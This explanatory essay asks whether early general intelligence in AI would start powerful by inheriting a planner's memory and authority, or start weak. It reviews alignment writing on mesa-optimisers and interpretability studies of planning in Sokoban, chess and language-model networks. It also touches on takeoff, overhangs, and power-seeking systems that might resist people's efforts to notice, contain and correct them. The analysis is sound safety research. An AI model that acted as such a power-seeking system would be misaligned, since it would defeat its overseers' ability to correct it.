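# Would Early General Intelligence Start Powerful or Grow Gradually out of Earlier Planning Systems?

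## The question and the two scenarios

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that could learn to reason about any subject, as people can, not only those covered in its training. Researchers disagree about how this ability would first appear. It might begin as a weak, rarely used addition to a system that runs mostly on learned habits, and gain influence over time. Or it might develop from an older part of the system that already made plans, and take over the memory, computing power and control over behaviour which that part had built up. Which of these happens would affect how fast AI progresses afterwards and how long people have to notice and fix a mistake.

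The second possibility comes from a footnote in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023) by Thane Ruthenis, a researcher in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goal-pursuing systems are. Ruthenis argues that people will get only one real chance at alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Most of his post deals with an AI whose general intelligence starts out weak. In the third footnote, he writes that general intelligence might instead have "terabytes of working memory, an overriding authority" from the moment it forms, and that its first task might be to work out how best to use itself. He writes that this depends on the path training takes, and suggests that general intelligence might grow out of an advanced planning module that already had all these benefits.

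He puts that suggestion as a question and gives almost no argument for it. He leans towards expecting general intelligence to be "pretty powerful from the start". In a *strong start*, general intelligence has large resources and authority from the moment it forms. In a *weak start*, it forms with little of either and gains them later. He still argues the rest of the post from a weak start, which he calls the more optimistic case, because he thinks his conclusions hold even there.

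### What training builds

Modern AI systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, the weights. Training usually works by gradient descent. The network produces an output, a scoring rule (the loss, written L) measures how bad that output was, and calculus shows how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Every weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

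w_new = w_old − η ∇L(w_old)

Here ∇L, the gradient, lists how steeply the loss rises with each weight, and η sets the step size. The procedure repeats this step very many times, and the network ends up following rules that nobody wrote.

To a first approximation, the process is greedy, meaning it makes changes that help a little now and does not build machinery that would help only later. In an earlier post, *Value Formation* (2022), Ruthenis treats gradient descent, biological evolution and the brain's reward circuitry as processes of this kind.

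Such a process can easily build a *heuristic*, a learned rule or circuit that maps a familiar kind of situation to a response without working out consequences. Another of Ruthenis's posts, *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* (2022), gives the example of an AI that plays platform games and has learned to jump when a projectile flies at the character and to move right when the goal lies to the right.

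A *world-model* is a system's internal representation of how its environment works. Heuristics can work surprisingly well without a coherent one. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan. Researchers at Harvard and MIT found that it relied on a patchwork of local guesses rather than a consistent street map. Its performance collapsed when they blocked 1% of the streets at random, though it could have found detours if it had a consistent map.

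Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes planning as using a model of how actions lead to outcomes (a world-model) to select actions whose outcomes rate highly by some criterion. In his example, organising a trip from New York to San Francisco takes planning, while pulling a hand off a hot stove looks like a reflex. *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* describes planning as a loop. The system generates a sequence of actions, uses the world-model to predict the result, and checks whether that result is good enough. If it isn't, the system generates another sequence that takes the failure into account, and repeats the process until a sequence passes. A *planning module* is a part of a system that compares possible courses of action in this way.

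A planner can be very good and still narrow. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a real planner, although its model of the world covers only the Go board. Such a system is *pre-general*, meaning it can plan or solve problems only in domains that training has prepared it for. He also warns that the line between heuristics and planning blurs quickly, since all complex thinking is made up of many simple steps.

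### The supposed general component

The *general-intelligence component* is the supposed part of a mind that can form new concepts in any domain and plan with them. In the discussion under his 2023 post, Ruthenis says this requires both the ability to represent any new environment and a planning algorithm that can use the new representation without practising first.

Ruthenis illustrates this with tic-tac-toe. A person who has lost all memory of the game hears the rules again and has an hour to think before playing against a machine that moves at random. Ruthenis expects the person to win easily. He thinks imagined practice games would help, but that most of the progress would come earlier, when the person looks over the rules and sees that the centre square is worth taking. A pre-general system that had never encountered the game would have to learn this through trial and error or further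 training.

The question of a strong or weak start assumes that such a component exists and that one could in principle tell it apart from the rest of the system. Some critics who commented on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* dispute this, arguing that general ability varies over a wide range, whereas Ruthenis thinks a system either has it or lacks it. His own 2022 account is also a little hard to reconcile with a separate component, since *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* describes agency as "just a mess of meta-heuristics", or rules for making better rules. If the critics are right, general intelligence doesn't form at a particular moment, and the remaining questions are how quickly flexible reasoning spreads through a system and how much of the system's behavior it comes to determine.

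### Two moments, four kinds of weakness

Even on Ruthenis's view, a general mind would not have to be powerful straight away. He distinguishes the mechanistic discontinuity, when training finishes assembling the component, from the "capabilistic" one, when the component's potential shows in what the system can do. He compares the gap to human prehistory, when people spent thousands of years hunting and gathering after their brains had reached modern size, and only then built civilizations. The parallel is loose, because what grew over those millennia was presumably culture and technology more than brainpower, whereas further training could enlarge an AI's component directly. He expects the first moment to come only slightly before the second, and in a strong start the two nearly coincide.

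Between the two moments, the component can be weak in four respects. Each has a counterpart in people.

| Respect | Human parallel | Weak start | Strong start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation and working memory | People differ in general mental ability and in how much they can hold in mind | Very little | Everything the planning module already used, perhaps "terabytes of working memory" |
| Frequency of use | People do not reason in a general way when they are not concentrating | Runs rarely | Runs for nearly every decision |
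| Being overridden by heuristics | Instincts often overrule conscious decisions | Gives way in most cases | Prevails when other components disagree |
| Skill in directing it | Equally intelligent people use their reasoning more or less well | The wider system does not yet know how to employ it | Its first task is to work out how best to use itself |

Ruthenis states the weak values outright, and three of the strong ones come from his footnote. The strong value for frequency is an inference. A component that grew out of a constantly used planner would presumably stay in constant use.

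The first two rows describe the component's *internal resources*, which are the computation, working memory and frequency of use it has inside the model. The third row describes its *authority*, which is how far its output determines what the system does when other components' outputs conflict with it. A component could have a lot of one and little of the other. For example, it could have a vast working memory but be overridden in every conflict.

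Skill, the fourth row, is the hardest to inherit. Learning when to call on a route planner doesn't teach a system when to call on something that can reason about labour law. So even if a component takes over a planner's memory and authority, the system might use it clumsily at first. The footnote's scenario avoids this difficulty because the component tackles the problem itself, with great success, but that may be a lot to expect of its first task.

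Which column applies depends largely on the order of events. In *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, the AI first becomes able to represent any environment and only then learns to plan within its representation of its current situation. Planning is therefore general almost as soon as it exists, but it starts weak. Heuristics overwhelm it at first, and it gains influence over successive rounds of training because it proves more useful. In the 2023 footnote, the order is reversed. The planner gains its memory and authority while it is still narrow, and becomes general only after it is already in control. Neither post reports an experiment, and Ruthenis describes the 2022 one as highly speculative and probably wrong in much of its detail.

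The component also does not have to descend from a planner. In a reply to a comment on the 2023 post, Ruthenis lists other possible ancestors, including the rules a system uses to look things up in its world-model and the mechanism that settles conflicts between heuristics. The ancestor matters because it determines what role and influence the component starts with. A component that grew out of the lookup rules might run constantly, since much of the system would depend on them, but have no control over what the system does.

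### Resources inside and outside the system

People use "resources" to mean two different things when discussing an AI. *Internal resources* are a component's share of the activity inside the model. *External resources* are the hardware, running copies, tools and permissions that people give to the whole system.

The confusion surfaced in the comments on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. Ruthenis had written that people would go on training a weak system until gradient descent gave the general component more computation and more privileges over the rest of the model. A commenter replied that he could not see how gradient descent could get the component more computation, or the ability to rewrite the weights, given how people build AI today. Both are partly right about computation. In a conventional network, engineers fix how much computation each pass uses, and training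 cannot raise that total, but it can change how the network divides it among the things it does. Giving the component the ability to rewrite the weights would be harder, and the commenter's doubt seems fair for conventional networks.

Suppose a delivery firm with 300 vans hands its routing to an AI system. The system has heuristics, such as "avoid the ring road before nine" and "load the farthest parcels first", and a planning module that tries out routes on an internal street map. The firm gives it one rack of servers, live traffic data and permission to send orders to the drivers' phones.

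In one version, the planner decides every action, and the heuristics only generate candidates. The planner simulates several hundred plans for the whole fleet, holds them in working memory while it compares them, and sends out the best one as orders.

In the other version, the heuristics settle 98 of every 100 decisions, and the planner runs only when no heuristic fits. It considers a single van and its next three stops, and a rule such as "never cross the river twice" can still cancel the result.

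On an ordinary day the two versions might perform about equally well. Now suppose that further training makes the planner general in both, so that it can form concepts no street map contains, such as a quarrel between the drivers and a depot manager, and plan with them. The first version is a strong start, because the planner can apply this ability to the whole fleet at once, draw on all its memory and issue its conclusions as orders. In the second version, the planner can use the ability only a few times a day, for one van at a time, and a rule about rivers often overrides the result. Deliveries hardly change, so someone watching them would have little reason to suspect that the planner had become general.

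The two versions have the same external resources and differ only in their internal ones. The firm can also change the external resources without changing the internal ones. If it were pleased with the second version, it might extend the system to ten cities and let it pay invoices and hire drivers. The general component would then have few internal resources, even though the system around it had many external ones. If the firm instead confined the first version to a test server with no connection to any phone, that system would have many internal resources and few external ones.

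The second version in ten cities also illustrates an *overhang*, which is capability or resources that are already present but unused, and that a small further change could release. If later training gave the component more authority, it would gain influence over money and staff that the firm had granted because the heuristics had performed well.

### Takeoff and control

*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and takeoff speed refers to how long this takes. Takeoff need not begin when the general component forms. A weak component might spend months inside a system that still falls well short of human ability overall. Those months would come before takeoff, so a weak start could delay takeoff without slowing it down.

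Human control means people's ability to "notice, contain, and correct" a problem before it becomes irreversible. Carlsmith uses this phrase for AI systems that do not seek power, and he finds it hard to see why people would fail at all three with such systems. He worries about systems that would actively work against the attempt. At the delivery firm, noticing the problem means finding signs of the new ability in the deliveries or inside the network. Containing it could be as simple as withdrawing the permission to send orders, provided somebody does it in time. To correct it, the engineers would have to change the planner itself, but in the second version the heuristics produce nearly all the behavior they can see.

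## How planning arises inside trained networks

General intelligence can inherit a planner's memory and authority only if training has already built a planner. It isn't obvious that gradient descent would build one, because gradient descent is greedy and a search over plans is a complicated mechanism that might be useless until most of its parts are in place. Two theoretical accounts describe how training could still produce a planner, and researchers have since looked inside several networks to see whether it did.

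### From reactions to plans

In *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, Ruthenis describes how an AI that plays platform games might develop from its first fixed reactions to its first plans. He offers the story as a conjecture to build intuition, since nobody has observed such a process.

At first the AI has only fixed reactions. Then the game changes so that jump height varies between levels. The AI learns to test its jump at the start of each level and adjust all its movement heuristics to the result. This is a modest achievement, because only one number varies and the system can store a ready-made correction for each value.

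Next, the rules start to combine. In some levels the jump button also fires a shot, and there are vases to avoid breaking, enemies to kill and spiked ceilings. Good play now needs rules about the combination, such as "don't jump near a vase". The system could memorise a correction for each of a few combinations, but with too many it has to work out new corrections while it plays. Ruthenis argues that this requires a goal inside the system, since it can't improve its behaviour in an unfamiliar way without some measure of what counts as better. The system tries something, checks the result against that measure and adjusts its heuristics. He calls this "live-fire re-training". It is already a kind of optimisation, but not yet planning, because the system learns only from what has actually happened.

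Live experiments are risky, since the character may die or break something valuable. Rehearsing first would be safer, and Ruthenis thinks the system could do this by building a crude world-model from its heuristics, which already contain some information about spikes, vases and shots. The system can then practise the new jump in an imagined level. At this stage the world-model describes a typical level rather than the one on the screen, so rehearsal can improve the system's general habits but can't show which ledge to jump to next.

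The last step requires a model of the current situation. Ruthenis thinks the pressure to develop one comes from levels that combine objects in more ways than a single typical model can cover, such as an enemy hiding in a vase. The system has to assemble a model of each level from reusable concepts, and it compresses the combinations it meets into new concepts to save memory. Eventually these concepts suffice to represent any environment. Once the system can model its own surroundings, it can run the planning loop, which Ruthenis expects to compete with the heuristics for control.

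Experiments can test this account's claims that training builds an internal search when situations become too varied to memorise, and that general concepts come before planning. Ruthenis hopes the order doesn't matter much, and for his purposes it may not, but inheritance requires the planner to come first.

### When training favours a planner

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, reach a similar view of the first part more abstractly. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search. They call a trained network that is itself an optimiser a mesa-optimiser, and they use the term without implying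 that the network contains a separate agent.

The condition they discuss at most length is variety. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so training has no reason to build a search for it. To show how this changes in a more varied environment, they give a toy model. Suppose that an environment contains N kinds of situation and that each needs its own policy. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Training has P bits to spend in total. It can spend f(x) of them on building an internal search, which then contributes x bits in whatever situation comes up. It has to divide the remainder among all N situations in the form of tuned heuristics. Each situation therefore receives

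(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits, and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this sum largest.

Suppose, for illustration, that P is 1,000 and that building a search of x bits uses up 5x² of it. With 10 kinds of situation, the best choice is x = 1, which gives each situation 100.5 bits, only slightly more than the 100 from heuristics alone. With 100 kinds, the best choice is x = 10. Building the search then uses up half of P, but each situation receives 15 bits, compared with 10 from heuristics alone. The model leaves out a lot, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge, but it gives a reason why memorising stops being practical at some point in Ruthenis's story.

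Search can also have an advantage in a less varied environment if training favours simple solutions. A general procedure for solving mazes takes less space to store than a list of every turn in a long maze. Training on a single long maze could therefore produce a network that can solve any maze.

Several other conditions depend on how engineers set up the system. Memory helps, because a network that can store intermediate results has longer to finish a search. A larger network can represent more algorithms, including searches. A penalty on running time works against search, and so does the common practice of using far more computation to train a network than to run it, since training can then do most of the computation in advance and produce well-tuned heuristics. The condition that Hubinger and colleagues call reachability is the hardest to assess. Gradient descent moves by small improvements,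 so it will find a search algorithm only if the partly built versions are useful too. Ruthenis's story can be read as proposing such a path, since each of his steps makes the AI better at the game.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimisers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than any that then existed. They also thought one would be hard to recognise, because researchers could learn little from looking inside a network.

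### A planner in a puzzle game

The most detailed evidence comes from small networks that play Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Guez and colleagues introduced the design of these networks in 2019. The networks have no built-in search or model of the game, and they learn by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. This setup comes close to the conditions that Hubinger and colleagues describe. The networks train on 900,000 different levels and carry memory from one move to the next.

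The network behaves as though it plans. For instance, it solves more levels if it has to stand still for a few steps before its first move. Complicated heuristics that benefit from extra time could also explain this, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside the network. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. One probe predicted, for every square, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. Another predicted how the player would next step onto each square. Both performed far better than probes given only the board, which suggests that the network, rather than the probes, had computed this information.

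When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. Over successive rounds of computation, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the network first formed an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

A probe can read information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tested whether changing the network's plans changed its behavior. They built levels with a short route, which the network would normally take, and a long one. They altered the network's internal activity so that it represented the short route as one it would never take and the first step of the long route as one it would take. The player took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered. For routes along which the player pushed a box, the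 change worked in 56% to 81% of cases. Random changes of similar size worked about a third of the time or less.

Bush and colleagues also examined copies of the network from the first 50 million steps of training. The copies with more readable plans gained more from extra thinking time, so the plans and the planning-like behaviour seem to have developed together. The evidence is limited, because the 200 levels of each type were reflections and rotations of only 25 designs, and the evidence about how plans form consists largely of examples. The researchers also found signs of planning in a second game and in a different type of network, but they say it remains unknown whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

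Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on harder, standard levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. When they edited the planned direction of a box, the box moved in the new direction in 49% of cases. This rose to 82% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted any success that didn't immediately ruin the level.

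The researchers also found that the player sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, even though every step slightly reduces its reward. The plan improves faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers forced the network to wait for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. The most likely explanation is that the network learned during training to give itself more time to plan.

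However, a network can form a plan without comparing it with others. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search in the strict sense of generating several plans and picking the one with the highest predicted value. They couldn't find anything in the network that represented a plan's value. Also, the levels where thinking time helped most were not the ones where a standard search algorithm had to examine the most positions.

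*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later partly answered this doubt by tracing the mechanism down to the weights. The network has 96 channels, each of which holds a value for every square of the board. In 59 of them, a high value on a square mostly means that a box or the player will move from there in a particular direction. Certain groups of weights extend a route by one square at a time. When a route meets a wall, negative values travel back along it and erase it. If two routes for the same box conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers cut the connections that cause this suppression in one test level, both routes stayed active.

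They tested how much the 59 channels mattered by deleting the information those channels had stored from earlier moves. This lowered the share of levels solved by 58 percentage points. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by about 10 points. The main findings also held in four other networks they trained separately.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that a mesa-optimiser of the kind Hubinger and colleagues predicted now exists. This is reasonable, but it depends on how strictly one reads the definition. The network does compare routes, though crudely, and it uses a partial model of what each push would do. A strict reader could object that it never scores a whole plan. Although training deducted a tenth of a point for every step, nothing in the plan represents a route's length. The network usually chooses shorter routes because they connect a box to its target sooner.

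Either way, the Sokoban network plans dozens of steps ahead, even though it has no general concepts and represents little beyond walls, boxes, targets and moves. Planning can therefore arise before a system can represent arbitrary environments, as the footnote about inheritance requires, rather than only afterward, as in Ruthenis's 2022 story.

### Chess with and without search

The chess evidence is a little older and less complete. It concerns Leela Chess Zero, an engine that combines a neural network with a conventional program that searches possible moves. The network researchers have studied has 15 layers and about 109 million weights (Cruz, 2025, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*). It can also choose moves without the search program.

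Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether the network looks ahead when it plays alone. They used puzzles with one clearly best line of play. In the first test, they changed a small detail of the board, such as a single piece, so that the network chose a different move. They then copied its internal activity from the altered board into a run on the original board, one square at a time. Copying had an unusually large effect on the network's choice at the square where the player's second move in the line would land, after the opponent's reply. In the second test, they cut a single connection that carried information from that square back to the square of the first move, which also had an unusually large effect on the network's choice.

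Their third test used a probe to predict the later move from the network's activity. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) repeated these tests in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, and their probe reached up to 90% accuracy on puzzles that the network solved. They also found many puzzles in which later layers override the look-ahead.

Jenner and colleagues traced look-ahead along one line of play but did not test whether the network compares several lines, so they did not show that it contains a planning module as defined here. They also chose unusually complicated positions, and look-ahead may be more useful in chess than in most tasks. In Leela's training games, a search program helps to choose the moves, and the network learns to match the program's preferences. Some of Leela's look-ahead may therefore imitate a planner that people had already built, whereas the Sokoban network had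 no planner to imitate.

A chess network that plays well without a search program may still look ahead internally. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues trained a network on position evaluations from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, and had it play without any search program. This work might suggest that strong play needs only very good heuristics, but "without search" describes only what surrounds the network. Leela's network also plays well alone. In tests by Sandmann and colleagues, it solved 89% of 10,000 puzzles and earned ratings between about 2,100 and 2,300 on the chess site Lichess. Both they and Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in that network.

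Still, networks have succeeded without a search program, which is a reason not to infer planning from skill. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that a network trained directly to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a search through a branching tree of moves. Tests so far have found something less than such a search. Sandmann and colleagues also cite Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who found that networks did arithmetic with a collection of heuristics, even though arithmetic has short, exact procedures and seems to call for an algorithm.

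### Planning in language models

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many can write out a plan before they answer. Latent planning takes place within the network's internal activity and never appears in the text. This is the kind of planning relevant to a module inside the network.

In the best-known example, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, report that the earlier study found a representation of "rabbit" active before the model wrote the word. When Lindsey and colleagues altered that representation, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed.

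Hanna and Ameisen use this case to set two conditions for latent planning. The model's representation of a future word must cause it to produce that word (forward planning), and must also cause it to choose earlier words that make that word fit (backward planning). Being able to read the future word from the model's activity isn't enough, because a probe could also predict the next numbers of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, and such a model wouldn't need to plan.

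Researchers tested five models from the Qwen-3 family, with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion weights. One task asked the models to continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" instead of "a", a model must already have selected "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a". The largest correctly wrote "an" more than 80% of the time, and it did worse when the researchers switched off its representations of the coming noun. The mid-sized models often failed, but strengthening these representations greatly improved their answers. These models seem to have had a planning mechanism that was too weak to work reliably.

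The models planned much less when they wrote verse. The largest model produced a true rhyme for about 60% of 985 opening lines, but usually without planning it. Near the end of the second line, it retrieved the sound that ended the first line and found a word to match. When the researchers substituted a different sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words had. A good couplet alone therefore doesn't show that a model planned it.

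*Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that, in three families of models, larger models carry more readable information about what they will write after a line break. But whether this information drives the output depends on the model's size and design, so larger models don't always use it to plan.

Hanna and Ameisen describe the abilities they found as piecemeal. A model may plan for "a" and "an" but not for rhyme, because the two tasks use different mechanisms and the first matters more for reducing its loss. They also suggest that planning might develop slowly because ordinary training supplies the correct earlier words whatever the model would have written, so choosing the wrong article never affects the next word. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own output, including its mistakes, which could create more pressure to plan. Their largest model is small by current standards,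 so their results are weak evidence about what the leading systems have learned.

### Whether planning is a single skill

Some people doubt that planning is a single ability even in humans. They think that what looks like long-term planning is a collection of separate habits that people learn from one another. For example, someone who orders a cake a week in advance may have learned from other people to order ahead, and thinking about cake triggers the habit. They need not have used a model of the coming week to work out how to get cake. Likewise, teenagers near the end of school may look at universities mainly because this is the normal thing to do. On this view, such habits serve long-term goals mainly because people have copied successful behaviour for thousands of years, rather than because anyone planned.

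The main argument for this view is that feedback on a plan can come long after the actions that led to it. Someone who orders a cake may eat it a week later, after a great many other actions, and it's hard to see how a brain could work out which of them led to the pleasure. Imitation avoids this problem. If people plan by imitation, the human case gives no reason to expect heuristics to grow into a general planner inside an AI, and there may be no simple core of agency for training to find.

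The evidence about people is mostly introspective, which makes it hard to check. The Sokoban network partly answers the objection, because it had nobody to imitate. It learned from rewards alone to connect an early push with a result many moves later, using a mechanism that works across the whole board. Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a level with sixteen times the area of its training levels by strengthening the weights that extend routes. However, a few dozen moves in a puzzle are much easier to learn from than a week of ordinary life. The objection also fits language models better, since they learn from human writing and, in Hanna and Ameisen's tests, planned in some tasks but not in others.

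The opposite view is that planning is one fairly simple search procedure, much the same for every goal, that draws on a much larger world-model. A narrow planner could then become general when its world-model did, and keep whatever memory and authority it already had. The Sokoban network doesn't fit this view well either. The weights that extend a route also encode where a push will move a box, so its search and its world-model are partly the same thing, and nobody could extract the search and give it a model of something else.

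Training a network on a single game can therefore produce a planner, which is the least that must be true for a general system to inherit its planner from a narrow one. But if other narrow planners resemble this one, training would have to rebuild much of the planner to make it general, and the planner might lose its earlier role in the system. The size of that role depends on how much of the network's computation and behaviour the narrow planner controls.

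## How much computation and authority a planner holds before it is general

When general intelligence grows out of a planner, its initial power depends largely on whether the planner gained control of the system before or after becoming general. General intelligence inherits any control the planner already had, and starts weak if the planner had none.

Inheritance of this kind needs no special mechanism. A component inside a trained network has authority because later parts of the network respond strongly to its output. If training enlarges a planner's world-model until it can represent anything, but the planner's output keeps the same form, the later parts will keep responding as before. Training would weaken that response only if the plans became less useful. That could happen for a while, since a planner that has just begun to use half-formed concepts may make new mistakes.

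A planner can also control only one part of a system's behaviour. Suppose the delivery firm's planner decides routes, while heuristics pay the invoices. If the planner becomes able to reason about invoices, its conclusions may still have no effect on how they are paid. General intelligence would then start with a lot of authority over routing and little over anything else. The planner's authority would extend to new domains if the system settled all conflicts by a single rule that favoured the planner, but not if it had separate arrangements for each kind of decision.

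### A search that works for the heuristics

*Value Formation* describes a system in which generality comes first. The system already has a world-model and a set of heuristics that together earn, say, half of the possible reward. Its environment is too complex for fixed heuristics to do much better, so training builds what Ruthenis calls *general-purpose search*. This is a function from a world-model and a target to actions:

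search(M, G) → actions

M is the current state of the world-model. G is a list of things represented in M, each with a desired value. The search returns the actions that, according to M, would bring those things as close as possible to their desired values. At the delivery firm, G might be no undelivered parcels at six o'clock at one time, and less than 900 litres of fuel used that day at another. A heuristic, by contrast, maps some part of M to a recommended action without representing any target.

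Because G can refer to anything in M, one search procedure can serve any goal the system can represent. The planner in the Sokoban network can't do this because its goal of getting boxes onto targets is built into how it works. But general-purpose search is still limited by the accuracy of its world-model. If the map shows a bridge that no longer exists, the search will route vans over it.

Ruthenis argues that giving the planner full control and having it pursue whatever the training process rewards would usually make the system worse, because heuristics contain knowledge that the world-model lacks. A rule such as "load the farthest parcels first" may work for reasons that the system doesn't represent anywhere, and a search that ignored the rule would lose the benefit.

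Suppose the heuristics earn 50 points out of 100, and the new search would earn 30 if it made every decision alone. If the search handles only the cases that no heuristic fits, the total rises to 55. A greedy training process will therefore give the search a small role, because full control would lower the score immediately, even if it would raise it much later.

The search also needs a goal. The world-model may not represent what training rewards, just as Stone Age people had no concept of the genes that evolution was selecting. Even if it does, building the right goal into the search could take many small changes, and the search would contribute nothing until training had finished them. Ruthenis concludes that the search must be useful in some other way in the meantime, and the heuristics can make it useful by giving it problems to solve.

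Ruthenis's argument depends on the heuristics containing information that the search lacks. It is much weaker if the search has an accurate world-model from the beginning, or if the heuristics are poor. He also treats the search as something that training adds to finished heuristics. Several heuristics might instead have shared some search machinery from early on, and general-purpose search might have grown out of that. The search would then have begun under the heuristics' control, and training wouldn't have had to connect the two.

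### Three ways to interfere with a search

Before the search exists, the heuristics need some way to settle conflicts. *Value Formation* supposes that they share a channel on which each one posts how strongly the situation activates it. These strengths need not be on a common scale. If one heuristic's strength ranges from 0 to 10 and another's from 30 to 500, the first always loses to the second, however good its recommendation. A new search would have to use the same channel, and its authority would depend on how much weight the channel gave its output.

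Ruthenis expects the heuristics to interfere with the search in three ways. They can interfere with its input by choosing or altering the problem it receives. A person in severe pain, for example, can think about little except how to stop it. The heuristics can interfere with the process by steering the search away from certain plans, as when someone afraid of flying never seriously considers a holiday that requires it. They can also interfere with the output by overriding the action the search selects, as when a person who has decided to stand still jumps back from a snake.

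Only interference with a planner's output looks like an override, so someone measuring its authority could easily miss other kinds of interference. Suppose the delivery system carries out every plan its search produces, but a heuristic always chooses the target. The search's plans are never overridden, but it has no influence over the system's goal.

This arrangement changes as the search gains access to the knowledge encoded in the heuristics. The search can record when a heuristic fires and what follows, or simulate situations and record which heuristics they activate. It can then write the results into the world-model in a form it can use for planning. Ruthenis thinks training would favour this over rewriting every heuristic in a readable form, which would take a long series of changes for each one.

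Meanwhile, training gradually gives the search more computation and a wider range of problems. It also lets the search influence which problems its later runs receive, so the heuristics have less control over its input. In the invented numbers, the search's score when acting alone gradually rises from 30 to past 55, after which training no longer favors keeping the heuristics in charge.

Nobody has observed this sequence in a network. The claim that training would produce a search that analyzes the rest of the system is especially speculative, because training might also transfer the heuristics' knowledge to the search through ordinary small adjustments. The more basic claim that training won't discard working heuristics for a search that currently does worse needs fewer assumptions.

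### Reconciling the weak and strong accounts

In both of Ruthenis's 2022 posts, heuristics outweigh planning at first. This seems to conflict with his footnote to *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, where he expects general intelligence to start strong. He doesn't reconcile the two accounts there.

The accounts would be compatible if a planner was weak only while it was still narrow. It would begin as a minor aid to the heuristics, prove useful, and gain memory and authority over many rounds of training before it became general. That would fit both the 2022 posts' claim that planning starts weak and the footnote's claim that general intelligence starts strong.

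For this to happen, a narrow planner must be able to outcompete the heuristics. *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* gives a reason why a general planner would. It leads the system into unfamiliar situations in search of better results, and heuristics do badly there, so training makes the system rely on planning even more. A narrow planner has this advantage only within the domains that training has prepared it for. It can handle new arrangements of familiar things, as the Sokoban network does with new levels, but outside those domains it fails along with the heuristics.

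A narrow planner can become dominant within one domain, as it did in the Sokoban network, which only plays one game. In a system with many tasks, a narrow planner would dominate everywhere only if training had prepared it for nearly all of them. *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* also raises the possibility that training might produce several planners in different parts of the network. If one of these became general, it would start with only the share of control it already had, at least until it displaced the others or merged with them.

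Engineers can avoid this contest altogether by designing a system in which the planner is in charge from the beginning.

### Systems built around a planner

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is the clearest example. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes how it combines a neural network with a search procedure that people wrote. Given a board position, the network outputs a probability for each move, which reflects how promising the move is, and an estimate of who will win. The search procedure uses these fast, heuristic estimates to explore possible continuations of the game.

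Each round of exploration starts at the current position and follows moves through a tree of positions. At every position already in the tree, the program picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of earlier rounds that tried this move, and P is the probability the network gave it. N is the number of earlier rounds that passed through the position, n is the number that tried this move, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network rated as probable and that the search has rarely tried. When a round reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program uses that evaluation to update Q for every move on the path. In competitive play, the program ends the search by choosing the move it has explored most often.

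The search can therefore override the network's initial ranking of moves. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B only 0.2. After 100 rounds, the search has tried A 70 times with an average result of 0.1, and B 30 times with an average of 0.4. With c equal to 1, A scores about 0.20 and B about 0.46. The search now concentrates on B, and if B's results remain better, the program will play B.

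Silver and colleagues measured how much the search added. The full program reached an Elo rating of 5,185, while the network alone, playing the move it rated most probable, reached 3,055. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four. By the standard Elo formula, the network alone would win roughly one game in 200,000 against the full program, though a prediction across such a large gap isn't reliable. The network alone was still a strong player, rated only slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015.

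These ratings understate the importance of the search, because the network had learned from it. During training, the program played against itself and ran 1,600 rounds of exploration for each move. The network then learned to predict how the search ranked the moves and who won the game. The planner's searches therefore improved its heuristics, which made later searches better.

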